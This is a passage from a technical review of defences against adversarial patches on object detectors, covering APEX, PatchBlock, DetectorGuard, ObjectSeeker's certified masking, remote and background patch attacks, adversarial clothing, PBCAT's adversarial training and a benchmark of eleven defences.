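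APEX is far too slow for use in a car, taking 6.94 to 9.21 seconds per picture on one NVIDIA A6000 workstation graphics card. Using eight cards reduces the average to 1.21 seconds per picture, but each card processes a different picture, so any one picture still takes just as long. APEX is better suited to checking recorded footage, or to examining a picture after a faster defence has flagged it.

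### Repainting instead of blacking out

Inpainting fills a hole with plausible new content, which avoids the problem of detectors mistaking a black square for a television. *DiffPAD* (2024), a defence for image classifiers, uses it for this reason and argues that it is necessary when a patch covers an important part of the picture. But no fill can recover what the patch hid. The network generates content based on the surroundings, so it could in principle paint in an object that was never there. Wang and colleagues chose LaMa partly because they thought more inventive image generators were more likely to do this.

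When Lin and colleagues added an inpainting network to NutNet on YOLOv2, AP rose from 75.9 to 80.3 for the Thys patch and from 70.8 to 72.9 for a natural-looking one. Speed on patched pictures fell to 43% of its earlier level. These gains are useful when time doesn't matter, but they are much smaller than the gain from finding the patch.

Repainting also doesn't make up for an incomplete mask. If part of the patch stays visible, the inpainting network may use its colours to fill the hole. This is a good reason to enlarge the mask first. Without that step, APEX lost between one and two points of mAP.

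### PatchBlock on small devices

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit et al., 2026) is a lighter defence designed for cameras and robots with small processors. It runs on the CPU while the detector runs on the GPU, and it needs neither SAM nor an inpainting network.

PatchBlock cuts the image into overlapping chunks, 50 pixels wide in the recommended setting, and computes each chunk's mutual information with its neighbours. It then finds outliers with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data until each item is alone. Unusual items need fewer splits because few others have similar values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose the splits deliberately instead of at random, which makes the search faster. They found abnormally high mutual information over patches, which fits the explanation that the estimate mostly measures how much the pixels vary.

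PatchBlock simplifies the outlying chunks rather than erasing them. It uses singular value decomposition to split each chunk into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength, and keeps just enough of the strongest ones to hold 85% to 90% of the chunk's information. Some of the adversarial patch therefore still reaches the detector. An attacker could try to build a patch from a few strong patterns, which would pass through almost unchanged.

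Processing a picture for person detection took 0.326 seconds on a laptop and 1.384 seconds on the Jetson Orin Nano, the smallest device tested. This is much faster than APEX, but the Jetson, where a light defence is most needed, still processes less than one picture per second.

PatchBlock raised average precision on INRIA from 14.28% to 92.86% under the Thys patch, but these figures equal 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The classification tests are more reliable because they used 1,000 pictures. In those tests, PatchBlock raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 3.0% to 68.65%, compared with 79.45% on clean pictures.

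The preprint of *PatchBlock* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the defence strategy, but neither version of the paper describes a patch trained against the defence.

### Does an effective patch have to look abnormal?

Natural-looking patches weaken these defences. PAD covered at least half of the patch in 85.90% of cases for a Thys patch, but in only 31.16% to 81.49% for six natural-looking ones. Under a natural-looking patch, NutNet raised YOLOv2's AP only from 63.7 to 70.8 and lowered YOLOv4's from 87.7 to 85.1. A natural appearance does not always make the attack itself weaker. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the flower-shaped patch harmed the undefended YOLOv3 more than the Thys patch did.

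Still, PAD and APEX found many of these patches. A patch can look natural to a person without matching its surroundings statistically. A picture of a dog on someone's chest, for example, has a sharp border and colours unrelated to the shirt. The attackers who made these patches also weren't trying to evade a mutual-information map. A harder test would be a patch that imitates the fabric around it and is trained against the whole defence. NutNet's conflicting gradients suggest that such a patch would lose some of its strength, but they don't show how much.

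The assumption also fails in the other direction, because many harmless things look abnormal. When Wang and colleagues filmed people with printed patches, attacks got past APEX 1.86% of the time when the person wore a plain white shirt, 6.28% with stripes and 6.97% with checks. On abstract paintings with added patches, APEX's false positive rate was 27.52%, and in one style the errors were especially common on faces.

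Painting over the logo on a T-shirt does little harm, since the person remains visible. A road sign is a more serious case. It is small, brightly coloured, sharply bounded and unlike the sky or wall behind it, so it meets most of the criteria for a patch. Wang and colleagues protected only people, and Jing and colleagues concentrated on them, so their main results don't measure how often the defences would erase a sign. Lin and colleagues tested NutNet on clean COCO pictures with 80 kinds of object, where it lowered mAP by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The loss for stop signs could be much larger than this small average.

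## ObjectSeeker: masking the image from every side, with a proof

NutNet, PAD and APEX can all fail if the attacker makes a patch that they don't detect. ObjectSeeker doesn't look for the patch. It makes copies of the image and blacks out a large part of each from the left, right, top or bottom, so that at least one copy should be free of the patch. The masks don't depend on what the image shows, so the attacker can't influence them. This makes it possible to prove that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects.

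### DetectorGuard, an alarm with a proof

ObjectSeeker's forerunner, *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), raises an alarm when it detects an attack. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that produces an objectness map, an estimate of whether each part of the image contains an object.

A patch has limited influence on this map. Each of the network's features depends on a window of 33 × 33 pixels, and the windows are 8 pixels apart, so a 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 × 416 picture. The network also sets negative scores to zero before adding them up, so although the patch can erase the evidence from those 64 features, it can't cancel the evidence from the others.

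The defender then compares the map with the detector's boxes. It clears the map inside each box, because the box already accounts for the objectness there. If a large cluster of objectness remains, the detector has probably missed an object, and the defender raises an alarm. If the detector reports a box where the map is empty, the defender trusts the detector, because the map often misses real objects.

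This rule does little harm on clean pictures. On PASCAL VOC with YOLOv4, AP fell from 92.9 to 92.4, with false alarms on 4.0% of clean pictures. But an object that the map misses has no protection.

DetectorGuard's proof covers an object if the detector finds it in the clean picture and a cluster would remain on the map wherever the attacker put the patch. For such an object, the defence always either reports a box that covers at least part of the object or raises an alarm. The proof does not cover the class label, so a person reported as a dog counts as a success. It doesn't cover appearing attacks either. An attacker could probably set off the alarm on purpose, since a patch can add objectness to the map.

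Certified recall is the share of a test set's real objects for which the proof succeeds. With YOLOv4 on VOC, DetectorGuard's certified recall was 24.6% for patches far from the object and 7.5% for patches on top of it. On COCO, the figures were 10.1% and 1.9%.

### Lines, masks and merged boxes

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, replaced the alarm with a repaired list of objects. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. The method needs no special training and works with any detector:

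1. Draw k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the picture. The default is k = 30.
2. For each vertical line, make one copy of the picture with everything to the left of the line blacked out, and another with everything to the right blacked out. Do the same above and below each horizontal line. This makes 4k copies, or 120 by default.
3. Run the detector on the original picture and on every copy.
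4. Discard a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of it lies inside a single box of the same class from the original picture.
5. Group the remaining boxes that largely overlap, merge each group into one, and add the results to the boxes from the original picture.

In a clean picture, the detector usually finds the object without any masking, so step 4 discards the duplicate boxes from the masked copies. If a patch hides the object in the original picture, no box from that picture matches the ones from the masked copies. Those boxes survive step 4, and the merged box restores the missing detection.

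Step 4 uses a measure called intersection over area (IoA), the share of one box that lies inside another:

IoA(X, Y) = (area shared by X and Y) / (area of X)

IoU would work badly here. If a mask covers the right half of a motorbike, the detector may draw a box around only the left half. That box has an IoU of 0.5 with the box around the whole motorbike, which makes them look like two different objects. Its IoA is 1, because it lies entirely inside the larger box.

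The order of the boxes matters because the half-motorbike's box lies entirely inside the whole motorbike's box but covers only half of it.

Running the detector on 120 extra copies could easily fill the output with false detections. ObjectSeeker limits this by setting a higher confidence threshold for boxes found in masked copies. With YOLOR on VOC, the threshold for the copies is 0.9 when the threshold for the original image is 0.5. Some errors still get through. For example, when a mask hides half of a motorbike, the detector may label the visible half as a bicycle. That label doesn't match the box from the original image, so step 4 keeps the false bicycle.

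Box filling would benefit from a similar rule, since Mitsubishi Electric leaves its merging step undefined.

### Why the defender need not know the patch's size

A defender who knows that every patch measures 32 × 32 pixels can try a 32 × 32 mask in every position, and one of the masks will cover the patch exactly. When the patch's size and shape are unknown, there are too many possible masks to try.

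Each ObjectSeeker mask covers the image from one edge to a line, so one of a line's two masks will cover any patch that lies entirely on one side of it. A wider patch crosses more lines, but the defender can use the next line, which is already in the set. The same 120 masks therefore work for squares, circles and long strips.

Different masked copies can also recover different objects. Suppose a patch lies between two pedestrians and hides both from the detector. Masking from the left removes the patch and the pedestrian on the left, but leaves the one on the right. Masking from the right also removes the patch but leaves the pedestrian on the left, so the merged output contains both.

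ObjectSeeker runs without knowing the size, shape or position of the patch. Only a tester who wants to measure the protection has to state which sizes, shapes and positions the attacker may use, because nobody can prove that an object is safe from a patch large enough to cover the whole picture.

### The certification argument

As with box filling, if a mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy is the same with or without the attack. A tester can therefore mask the clean picture and run the detector on it to find out what the detector will report for that copy under attack, without making any patches.

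This is not yet enough for a proof, because the patch is still visible in the original picture and in many of the other copies. The attacker may be able to create boxes there that interfere with steps 4 and 5. The proof has to show that a good box survives the merging, or that whatever replaces it also covers part of the object.

Let G be the object's true box and B a box from a patch-free copy. Let τ be the limit in step 4, which is 0.6 by default. If step 4 keeps B, step 5 can only enlarge it, so the final box covers at least as much of the object as B does.

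If step 4 discards B, some box in the original picture must cover more than τ·|B| of its pixels, where |B| is the area of B. Some of those pixels may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of B that lies outside G. The box that displaced B must therefore cover more than this share of the object:

(τ·|B| − |B outside G|) / |G|

The tester chooses T, the share of the object that the defence must cover. The object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, at least one mask covers the patch and leaves a box B for which this expression exceeds T. The guarantee holds for any pattern the attacker puts in the patch, including one trained against ObjectSeeker.

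Xiang and colleagues set T to 0 in their main tests, so covering any part of the object is enough. With τ at 0.6, a box qualifies if less than 60% of it lies outside the object. The formula's maximum value is τ, which it gives for a perfect box around the whole object. The default settings therefore can't guarantee that a box will cover more than 60% of an object, although in practice it may cover all of it.

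### An example with two lines

Suppose a 400 × 400 picture has one vertical line and one horizontal line, both through the middle. A person 80 pixels wide and 240 high stands between 160 and 240 pixels from the left edge and between 100 and 340 pixels from the top. A 60 × 60 patch on their chest starts 170 pixels from the left and 130 from the top. The two lines give four masks:

| Side blacked out | Whole patch covered? | Share of person visible |
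|---|---|---:|
| Left | No | 50% |
| Right | No | 50% |
| Top | Yes | 58% |
| Bottom | No | 42% |

Only the mask over the top half removes the whole patch. If the detector recognises the hips and legs in the copy with that mask and draws a "person" box 100 pixels wide and 140 high, then 11,200 of the box's 14,000 pixels lie inside the person's true box and 2,800 outside.

The attacker can't change this box. If nothing displaces it, the output covers 58% of the person. To displace it, the attacker has to make the detector draw another "person" box in the original picture that covers more than 8,400 of this box's pixels. At most 2,800 of those pixels can lie outside the person, so the attacker's box must cover more than 5,600 pixels, or 29%, of the person, and the defence still reports a person there.

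But the person isn't certified yet, because the attacker could put the patch somewhere else. If the patch is 40 pixels lower, both lines run through it and none of the four masks covers it. With 30 lines in each direction, the lines are 13 pixels apart. One mask then covers the lower patch and leaves 44% of the person visible, from the thighs down.

A patch is hardest to defend against when it is near the middle of the body. Any mask that covers it there leaves at most about a third of this person visible, so the detector has to recognise them from their head and shoulders or their lower legs. A patch in a distant corner is much easier to handle, because a mask can cover it without hiding any of the person.

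### How many objects can be certified?

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against a square patch covering 1% of the picture. They call a patch "over" if any part of it lies inside the object's true box, "far" if the gap between it and the object is more than 10% of the picture's height and width, and "near" otherwise.

They used two detectors, YOLOR and a two-stage detector called Swin, on VOC, COCO and KITTI, a set of pictures taken from a car. They measured certified recall at settings where the defended detector finds 80% of the objects in clean pictures, or 60% for COCO. In these results, the defence must also give the right class label:

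| Pictures | Detector | Clean AP@0.5, without / with defence | Certified, far | Certified, near | Certified, over |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VOC | YOLOR | 94.3 / 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | Swin | 93.9 / 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 70.3 / 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | Swin | 69.6 / 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| KITTI | YOLOR | 93.2 / 92.9 | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
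| KITTI | Swin | 89.5 / 89.4 | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

The 82.3% for KITTI is higher than the 80% of objects found in clean pictures. This is possible because the clean test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while the certificate only requires a box that covers some part of the object.

ObjectSeeker has much higher certified recall than DetectorGuard. When Xiang and colleagues ran both on YOLOR and ignored class labels, certified recall for far patches on VOC was 61.9% with ObjectSeeker and 32.7% with DetectorGuard. For patches over the object on COCO, it was 18.1% with ObjectSeeker and 3.0% with DetectorGuard.

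The last column matters most for a person who carries a patch. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same for a patch in any position as for a patch over the object, because patches over the object are the hardest to defend against. So if the attacker can put the patch anywhere, between 77% and 90% of objects have no guarantee.

Many of these objects are too small. In COCO, 47.2% of objects cover less than 1% of the image, so the test patch is larger than the object and can often hide it completely. In VOC, 9.7% of objects are this small.

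An object without a certificate may still be safe from attack. The proof may fail at just one patch position, and an attacker would still have to find a pattern that works there. Certified recall is therefore a lower bound on protection within the threat model.

When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for far and near patches, but it changed more for patches over the object. The patch's shape also had little effect. Certified recall for patches over the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for rectangles ranging from 16 times as wide as they were high to 16 times as high as they were wide.

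Requiring the detector to find more than a small part of the object makes a bigger difference. Averaged over different values of T, certified recall with YOLOR on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for near patches and 4.35% for patches over the object.

These results are from 2022. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD and NutNet kept AP above 80 under patches from the T-SEA attack and did better than the certified defences they tested. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a certificate also covers patches outside the benchmark, including ones that nobody has made yet.

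### The running cost

With 30 lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per picture. More lines help because a mask can stop closer to the patch, but Xiang and colleagues found little benefit beyond 30. When the defense must run in less than about 20 times the detector's normal running time, DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker. DetectorGuard roughly doubles the running time on one graphics card and adds almost nothing on two.

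ObjectSeeker can process its masked copies of the image in parallel. With 10 lines in each direction, or 41 runs, a VOC picture took 771 milliseconds on one NVIDIA RTX A4000 card and 117 on eight. Reducing the picture size from 1,280 to 640 pixels cut the time to about 40 milliseconds, or 25 pictures per second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%.

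ObjectSeeker can keep up with video, but only with eight graphics cards per camera. Unlike with APEX, the extra cards shorten the wait for each picture, because they divide the copies of that picture among them. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames, or using the defence on recorded footage.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers attacks that try to hide an object with one patch of a stated size and shape in a stated set of positions. Several patches, or an adversarial background, can defeat ObjectSeeker because a mask from one side may not remove them all.

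The certificate doesn't guarantee an accurate box. A box around the whole 400 × 400 picture in the example would cover 100% of the person, so it would satisfy the certificate for any T below 1, although its IoU with the person is only 0.12. An attacker might be able to cause this with a patch that makes the detector draw one enormous "person" box in the original picture, because step 4 would then discard every accurate "person" box from the masked copies. The system would still report a person, but without an accurate location.

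Xiang and colleagues recognise that large boxes are a problem and offer a version of ObjectSeeker that certifies an IoU above 0.5. This version works only for far patches, which a mask can remove without coming close to the object. Its certified recall with YOLOR was 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. They say that near patches and patches over the object require much better merging rules.

The proof also doesn't cover appearing attacks, because ObjectSeeker, like box filling, keeps every box from the original picture. The masked copies could add more false objects, which certified recall doesn't count. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a certified defence for networks that list the objects in a picture without locating them, reports certified precision as well as certified recall. A similar measure for detectors would show how many false objects an attacker could make them report.

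A camera operator also can't use the certificate to check whether a particular object is safe, because computing it requires a clean picture and the object's true box, and the operator has neither. Certified recall is measured on the test set, and the operator has to assume that their own scenes are similar. *MRCert* (2026) addresses part of this problem for image classifiers by trying to certify predictions on pictures that already contain a patch.

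In their proof, Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can set the patch's pixels to any value, although printers and lighting would limit a real attacker. Some objects that fail the test may therefore be safe from any patch that someone could print.

### Fixed masks and masks chosen from the output

ObjectSeeker has a proof because its masks depend only on the picture's dimensions and the number of lines, which the attacker can't change. Box filling has no proof because it takes its masks from the suppressed boxes in the attacked picture, so the attacker can influence which masked copies exist.

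But fixed masks also erase more of the picture. In the earlier box-filling example, blacking out the torso left 62.5% of the person visible, including the head and legs. A mask that starts at the edge of the picture can't do this. One that covers a chest patch from above also covers the head, and one that covers it from below also covers the legs. Box filling may therefore recover some people whom ObjectSeeker misses, as long as the attacker hasn't tampered with the list of boxes.

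A defender who knew the maximum patch size might combine the advantages of both by sliding a somewhat larger square mask across the image in fixed steps. The attacker would have no influence over the masks, and the head and legs could both stay visible. A larger patch would break the guarantee, whereas ObjectSeeker would run unchanged and still protect many objects that the patch doesn't touch.

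## Attacks that no single fill can isolate

Box filling and ObjectSeeker both black out one region in each copy of the picture. This works if some region covers enough of the attacker's pixels to break the pattern and leaves enough of the object visible to be detected. Such a region usually exists for a patch on a person's chest, but may not exist for a pattern beside the object, several patches, a whole background or a full set of clothes.

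### A pattern beside the stop sign

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, hid stop signs from YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with a pattern that does not touch the sign. (A different Lin led the work on NutNet.) On 500 COCO photographs, the best versions of the pattern made YOLOv3 miss the sign in 66.6% of pictures and YOLOv5 in 58.6%, compared with 24.0% and 6.7% for Lee and Kolter's older attack. The main results give no miss rate for unaltered pictures, so the detectors may have missed some of these signs without the attack.

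In the simulator test, a car drove towards a stop sign with and without the pattern below it. YOLOv3 detected the sign throughout the nine-second video without the pattern, but missed it 58.89% of the time with the pattern, mostly in the last five seconds, when the car was closest. A printed version also worked on a real sign. It was less reliable from far away, where it took up little of the camera's view, and it stopped working at about 50 degrees to either side.

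The attack breaks box filling's assumption that a suppressed box will cover the patch and spare the object. The suppressed boxes for a hidden sign lie around the sign, so filling one erases the sign and leaves the pattern. Filling a taller box around both erases both. Filling only the pattern would remove almost no useful content, because the pattern covers no part of the sign. YOLO does compute boxes over the pattern, but they will probably score near zero, below the defender's minimum, unless the pattern happens to look like an object.

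Even the sign's own boxes may be hard to use. Lin and colleagues trained some versions to make the detector's internal features resemble those it produces when the sign is covered. If that succeeds, the sign's boxes could also score close to zero. Canaries and APEX, which also start from low-scoring boxes, would then have no usable boxes to examine.

Defences that don't depend on boxes should work better. A patch finder such as SAC searches the whole picture, and ObjectSeeker certifies more objects when the patch lies outside them. But the main experiments on these triggers include no defence, so this is only a prediction. Patch finders may also be vulnerable because some, including SAC and PatchZero, use segmentation networks, and *Delving into the Remote Adversarial Patch in Semantic Segmentation* reports that a remote patch can change how such a network labels an object elsewhere in the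 picture.

### How influence spreads from a remote patch

*Optimal Remote Adversarial Patches are NOT Rectangles* (Oonishi and Nakai, 2022) uses a simple model to explain how a patch affects the detection of objects it doesn't touch. Many of YOLOv2's layers use 3 × 3 filters, which compute each new value from a cell and its eight neighbours. The paper's model treats every such filter as a plain average of those nine values.

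A patch pixel starts with an influence of 1. After one layer, it has an influence of 1/9 on its own cell and on each of the eight neighbours. After two layers, its influence covers 5 × 5 cells, with 9/81 in the centre, 6/81 directly beside it and 1/81 in each corner. With more layers, the lines of equal influence near the pixel become roughly circular, and the influence weakens with distance.

These circles get large because YOLOv2 shrinks the picture as it processes it. Six of its 3 × 3 layers work on the final 13 × 13 grid, where each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Those six layers alone can spread influence 192 pixels in every direction, almost half the width of the picture.

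If influence spreads in circles, the strongest remote patch for an object in the middle of the picture should be part of a circle around it. Oonishi and Nakai tested this on YOLOv2. They took the highest score (objectness times class probability) for the attacked class in each picture and averaged it over the pictures. This measures the detector's confidence, not its recall.

An earlier study, *Multiple Remote Adversarial Patches*, had reported an average of 50.95% with Saha and colleagues' single patch and 12.81% with two rectangular ones. The two patches had about the same total area as the single one, but their positions also differed. On another detector, SSD, two patches lowered the average from 24.52% to 6.12%. When Oonishi and Nakai replaced the two rectangles with arcs of equal area, the YOLOv2 average fell further, to 9.27%. It fell from 26.20% to 12.71% for people but rose for six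 of the 20 classes.

Some of these scores are low enough to hamper any defence that starts from suppressed boxes. The average for horses was 0.05%, so at most 1% of the pictures could have contained a horse box with a combined score of 5% or more. A defender who ignored boxes below that level would have had almost nothing to fill. Objectness alone may have stayed higher, though. YOLOv2 is also an old detector, and Feng and colleagues needed a patch larger than the person to push YOLOv8's scores that low. Still, the YOLOv2 result shows that suppressed boxes don't always keep a usable score, even when the patches cover less than 6% of the picture.

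Oonishi and Nakai (2025), in *Universal Shape of Strong Remote Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, looked for patch shapes that work across many images. The strongest shape depended on the network's structure, and in a setting that imitates driving it was a crescent. Tests that use only squares may therefore underestimate remote attacks. SAC's completion guarantee requires a square patch, so it would not apply to a crescent.

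Small objects seem to be harder to attack with a distant patch. Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* that detectors use less convolution to find small faces, which severely restricts the area from which a patch can affect their detection.

### Several patches at once

ObjectSeeker defends well against one remote patch because it can mask from the patch's side of the image without covering the object. If there are two patches, one to the left of the object and one to the right, a mask from the left that covers both must also cover the object between them. A mask from above or below may still work if the patches are small and at the same height, but it will cover the object too if the patches extend along the object's full height.

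*Object Seek-and-Hide* reports that ObjectSeeker's protection falls sharply when an attacker uses several remote patches, though its abstract gives no figures for the drop. Oonishi and Nakai argue that ObjectSeeker's designers built it mainly for a single patch that one mask can remove and paid too little attention to several remote patches.

This doesn't refute the proof by Xiang and colleagues, which covers only a single patch. But that limit matters in practice because an attacker who can put up one poster can usually put up another.

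A defender could extend the method by masking from several sides in the same copy, leaving only a rectangular window visible. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, there are 435 ways to choose a pair in each direction, which gives 189,225 windows. At 10 milliseconds per run, one picture would take more than half an hour. Ten lines in each direction would give 2,025 windows and take about 20 seconds, but the windows would fit the objects less closely. Each extra copy would also add another chance of a false detection.

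An alarm is much easier to provide than a repair. Feng and colleagues' defence caught nearly every attack that used several patches.

### A pattern across the whole scene

*Adversarial Background*, a poster at the 2025 vehicle security symposium VehicleSec, spreads the pattern over the entire scene. Onoda's coauthors include Oonishi, Nakai and Koseki, who developed box filling. In simulation on the VOC dataset, the pattern lowered recall for people by 43 points on YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker running. In a physical test with a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

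ObjectSeeker assumes that one of its masks can remove the whole pattern and leave part of the person visible. Here, any masked copy that shows part of the person also shows the patterned background next to it. To remove the pattern completely, the defender would have to mask everything except the person, which requires knowing where the person is. The rectangular windows described above would reduce the pattern to a border around the person, if the defender had enough compute to run them.

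The attack is again outside ObjectSeeker's single-patch threat model, so the proof still holds, even though the poster's abstract describes ObjectSeeker as defeated. If recall started at about the same level in both simulations, ObjectSeeker prevented only 8 points of the 43-point loss. But the abstract doesn't give the starting recall, or the share of frames in which the detector missed the person against an ordinary background. A monitor also gives the attacker bright colours and a flat surface, so the test is weak evidence about printed material outdoors.

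*Attack Anything* (2024) also attacks detectors through the background alone and reports success in digital and physical tests on a range of objects and models. An attacker would have difficulty controlling everything behind a pedestrian on a public street, so a fixed security camera that always faces the same wall is a more plausible target.

### Clothes that carry the pattern

A pattern can also cover most of the object. AdvTexture is a repeating texture that an attacker can print on cloth and sew into an outfit, so it works from many angles. It comes from the same TC-EGA method as the repeating patches in earlier tests. AdvCaT is a similar attack whose patterns resemble ordinary camouflage clothing.

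Filling relies on enough of the object being left after the pattern is removed. If the pattern covers a person's clothes from neck to ankles, a correct fill leaves little more than the head and hands. A mask that followed the clothes exactly would preserve the person's outline, which a detector might recognise, but a rectangular fill would erase the outline too.

*PBCAT* (2025) tested several defences against both textures on Faster R-CNN, with a 3D model of a person in adversarial clothes placed in 130 photographs. It used the INRIA photographs for the Thys patch. In each case, the attacker knew about the defence. The comparison includes Jedi, which removes areas with unusually high entropy (roughly, a lot of unpredictable detail), and AdvOD, which retrains the detector on pictures with faint adversarial changes to every pixel. The scores are AP@0.5:

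| Defence | Thys patch | AdvCaT | AdvTexture | Clean, 3D person | Clean, INRIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 86.4 | 96.2 |
| PatchZero | 38.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 96.2 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 81.1 | 96.1 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 88.1 | 92.3 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 24.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 86.4 | 95.9 |
| AdvOD | 56.1 | 39.6 | 30.5 | 92.5 | 95.9 |
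| PBCAT | 77.6 | 56.4 | 60.2 | 92.5 | 95.4 |

None of the defences that alter the picture scored above 5 against either texture, meaning the detector missed almost everyone. The scores don't show whether the defences failed to find the clothes or found them and erased the person, since the attacker was trying to fool the defence as well as the detector.

### Retraining the detector instead

PBCAT leaves the picture alone and changes the detector's weights through adversarial training, which means attacking the detector during training and teaching it the right answer. It uses two kinds of change to the picture at once. A strong change, δp, affects small squares on the objects, and a faint one, δg, affects every pixel. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

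average over images x of [ max over δp and δg of L( f_θ(x + M·δp + δg), y ) ]

where y is the correct set of boxes and labels, L is the detector's error, and M is a mask that is 1 inside the chosen squares. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, δp can change a pixel by up to 64/255 and δg by up to 4/255.

To choose the squares, PBCAT places a patch at a random position inside an object's box and divides the patch into an 8 × 8 grid. It keeps the 32 squares where small pixel changes would affect the detector's error most. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector also learns from unaltered objects.

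Training on patches alone gave the detector little protection against adversarial clothes, with an AP of 35.4 against the Thys patch but only 1.6 against AdvTexture. Adding the faint change to the whole picture raised AP to 72.8 against the Thys patch and 24.9 against AdvTexture, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it further, to 77.6 and 63.3. (The main comparison lists 60.2 for the same AdvTexture test.) In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the width and height of the training patches lowered AP against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because large, strong patches destroyed too much of each object for the detector to learn from it.

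Clean accuracy fell little or not at all in these tests. AP on clean INRIA pictures fell from 96.2 to 95.4. On the clean 3D pictures it rose from 86.4 to 92.5, but AdvOD reached the same score, so the gain probably comes from the training setup they share. Both tests measure only the detection of people, and *PBCAT* reports a slight loss of clean accuracy in general.

PBCAT does not slow detection, since the trained detector still runs once per picture. Training took 44 hours on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD. PBCAT limits the training time by updating the attack and the detector's weights in the same pass through the network.

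The protection is far from complete. On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, *PBCAT* raised AP@0.5 from 18.4 to 37.8 against patches covering 1% to 5% of each object's box. Results also varied between detectors. AP rose only from 0.3 to 16.8 under AdvTexture on DN-DETR, a more recent design, and only from 53.9 to 58.0 under the Thys patch on FCOS.

There are no results for YOLO, the detector family that most of the filling defences were built and tested on. Training has to start from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) that has already been adversarially trained, and nobody had released one for YOLO. A company that buys a finished detector may not be able to retrain it, but can still put a filling defence in front of it.

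PBCAT's adaptive test is easier to trust than most because the retrained detector has no thresholds or masking steps to block the attacker's gradients, so the attacker can optimise against it directly. The four videos of people in adversarial clothes, recorded indoors and outdoors, are weaker evidence. In them, the retrained detector found the wearer in most frames, while the ordinary detector often failed to.

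### Results that contradict a defence's own claims

SAC and PatchZero were built to find patches, so the clothing scores are outside the scope of their claims. The Thys patch is a fairer test because it is a confined square, though a picture of several people contains several of these patches.

In *PBCAT*'s test, an attacker who knew about the defence removed nearly all of PatchZero's benefit. AP@0.5 was 38.5 with the defence and 37.3 without it. Xu and colleagues had found a large benefit in their own adaptive test, and this result is direct evidence against their argument that enough rounds of training make the patch finder robust. However, *PBCAT* had to rebuild PatchZero from its published description, and a poorly trained copy would also score badly.

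SAC, run with the weights its inventors released, still raised AP by about 20 points in the same test. This supports their claim that SAC helps even against an informed attacker, although AP remained 39 points below its level on clean images. Local gradients smoothing did worse than no defence, as it had against the Thys patch in the PAD tests.

Jedi's score should be read with more caution. *PBCAT* names SAC, with 57.1, as the best of the defences that don't retrain the detector, but its table gives Jedi 64.4, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If Jedi's figure is right, a defence that looks for unusual statistics did better against informed patch attacks than either of the trained patch finders.

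## Eleven defences under one test, with and without adaptive attackers

SAC did well in its inventors' tests, moderately well in *PBCAT*'s and badly in those of Feng and colleagues. Each group chose its own patches, pictures and detectors, so these scores can't be compared directly. In a benchmark published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences on the same pictures, but they did not include box filling.

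### The pictures, patches and defences

The benchmark starts from 1,000 photographs drawn from the test sets of INRIA and COCO. Zheng and colleagues made 88 patches by using eight attack methods against each of eleven detectors. They made six more with five other methods, each used on only one or two detectors. Pasting each of the 94 patches into all 1,000 photographs produced 94,000 attacked images of 416 × 416 pixels. In the hiding attacks, every person carries the patch.

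Besides SAC, PAD, NutNet, local gradients smoothing, Jedi and the two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, the benchmark includes four defences that work as follows:

- NAPGuard is itself an object detector, trained to draw boxes around patches instead of people or cars. Its inventors designed it with natural-looking patches in mind and trained it on GAP, a set of 9,266 pictures with 25 kinds of patch.
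- Adyolo adds "patch" to the list of objects that a YOLO detector can recognise.
- Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside a neural network and masks the pixels responsible.
- DIFFender uses a text-guided image generator to find the patch and paint over it.

In the main test, the attacker has full access to the detector but ignores the defence. The table gives AP@0.5 for people. The "worst" column shows the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack in that test. The last column comes from Zheng and colleagues' supplement.

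| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Worst AP under attack | AP on clean pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
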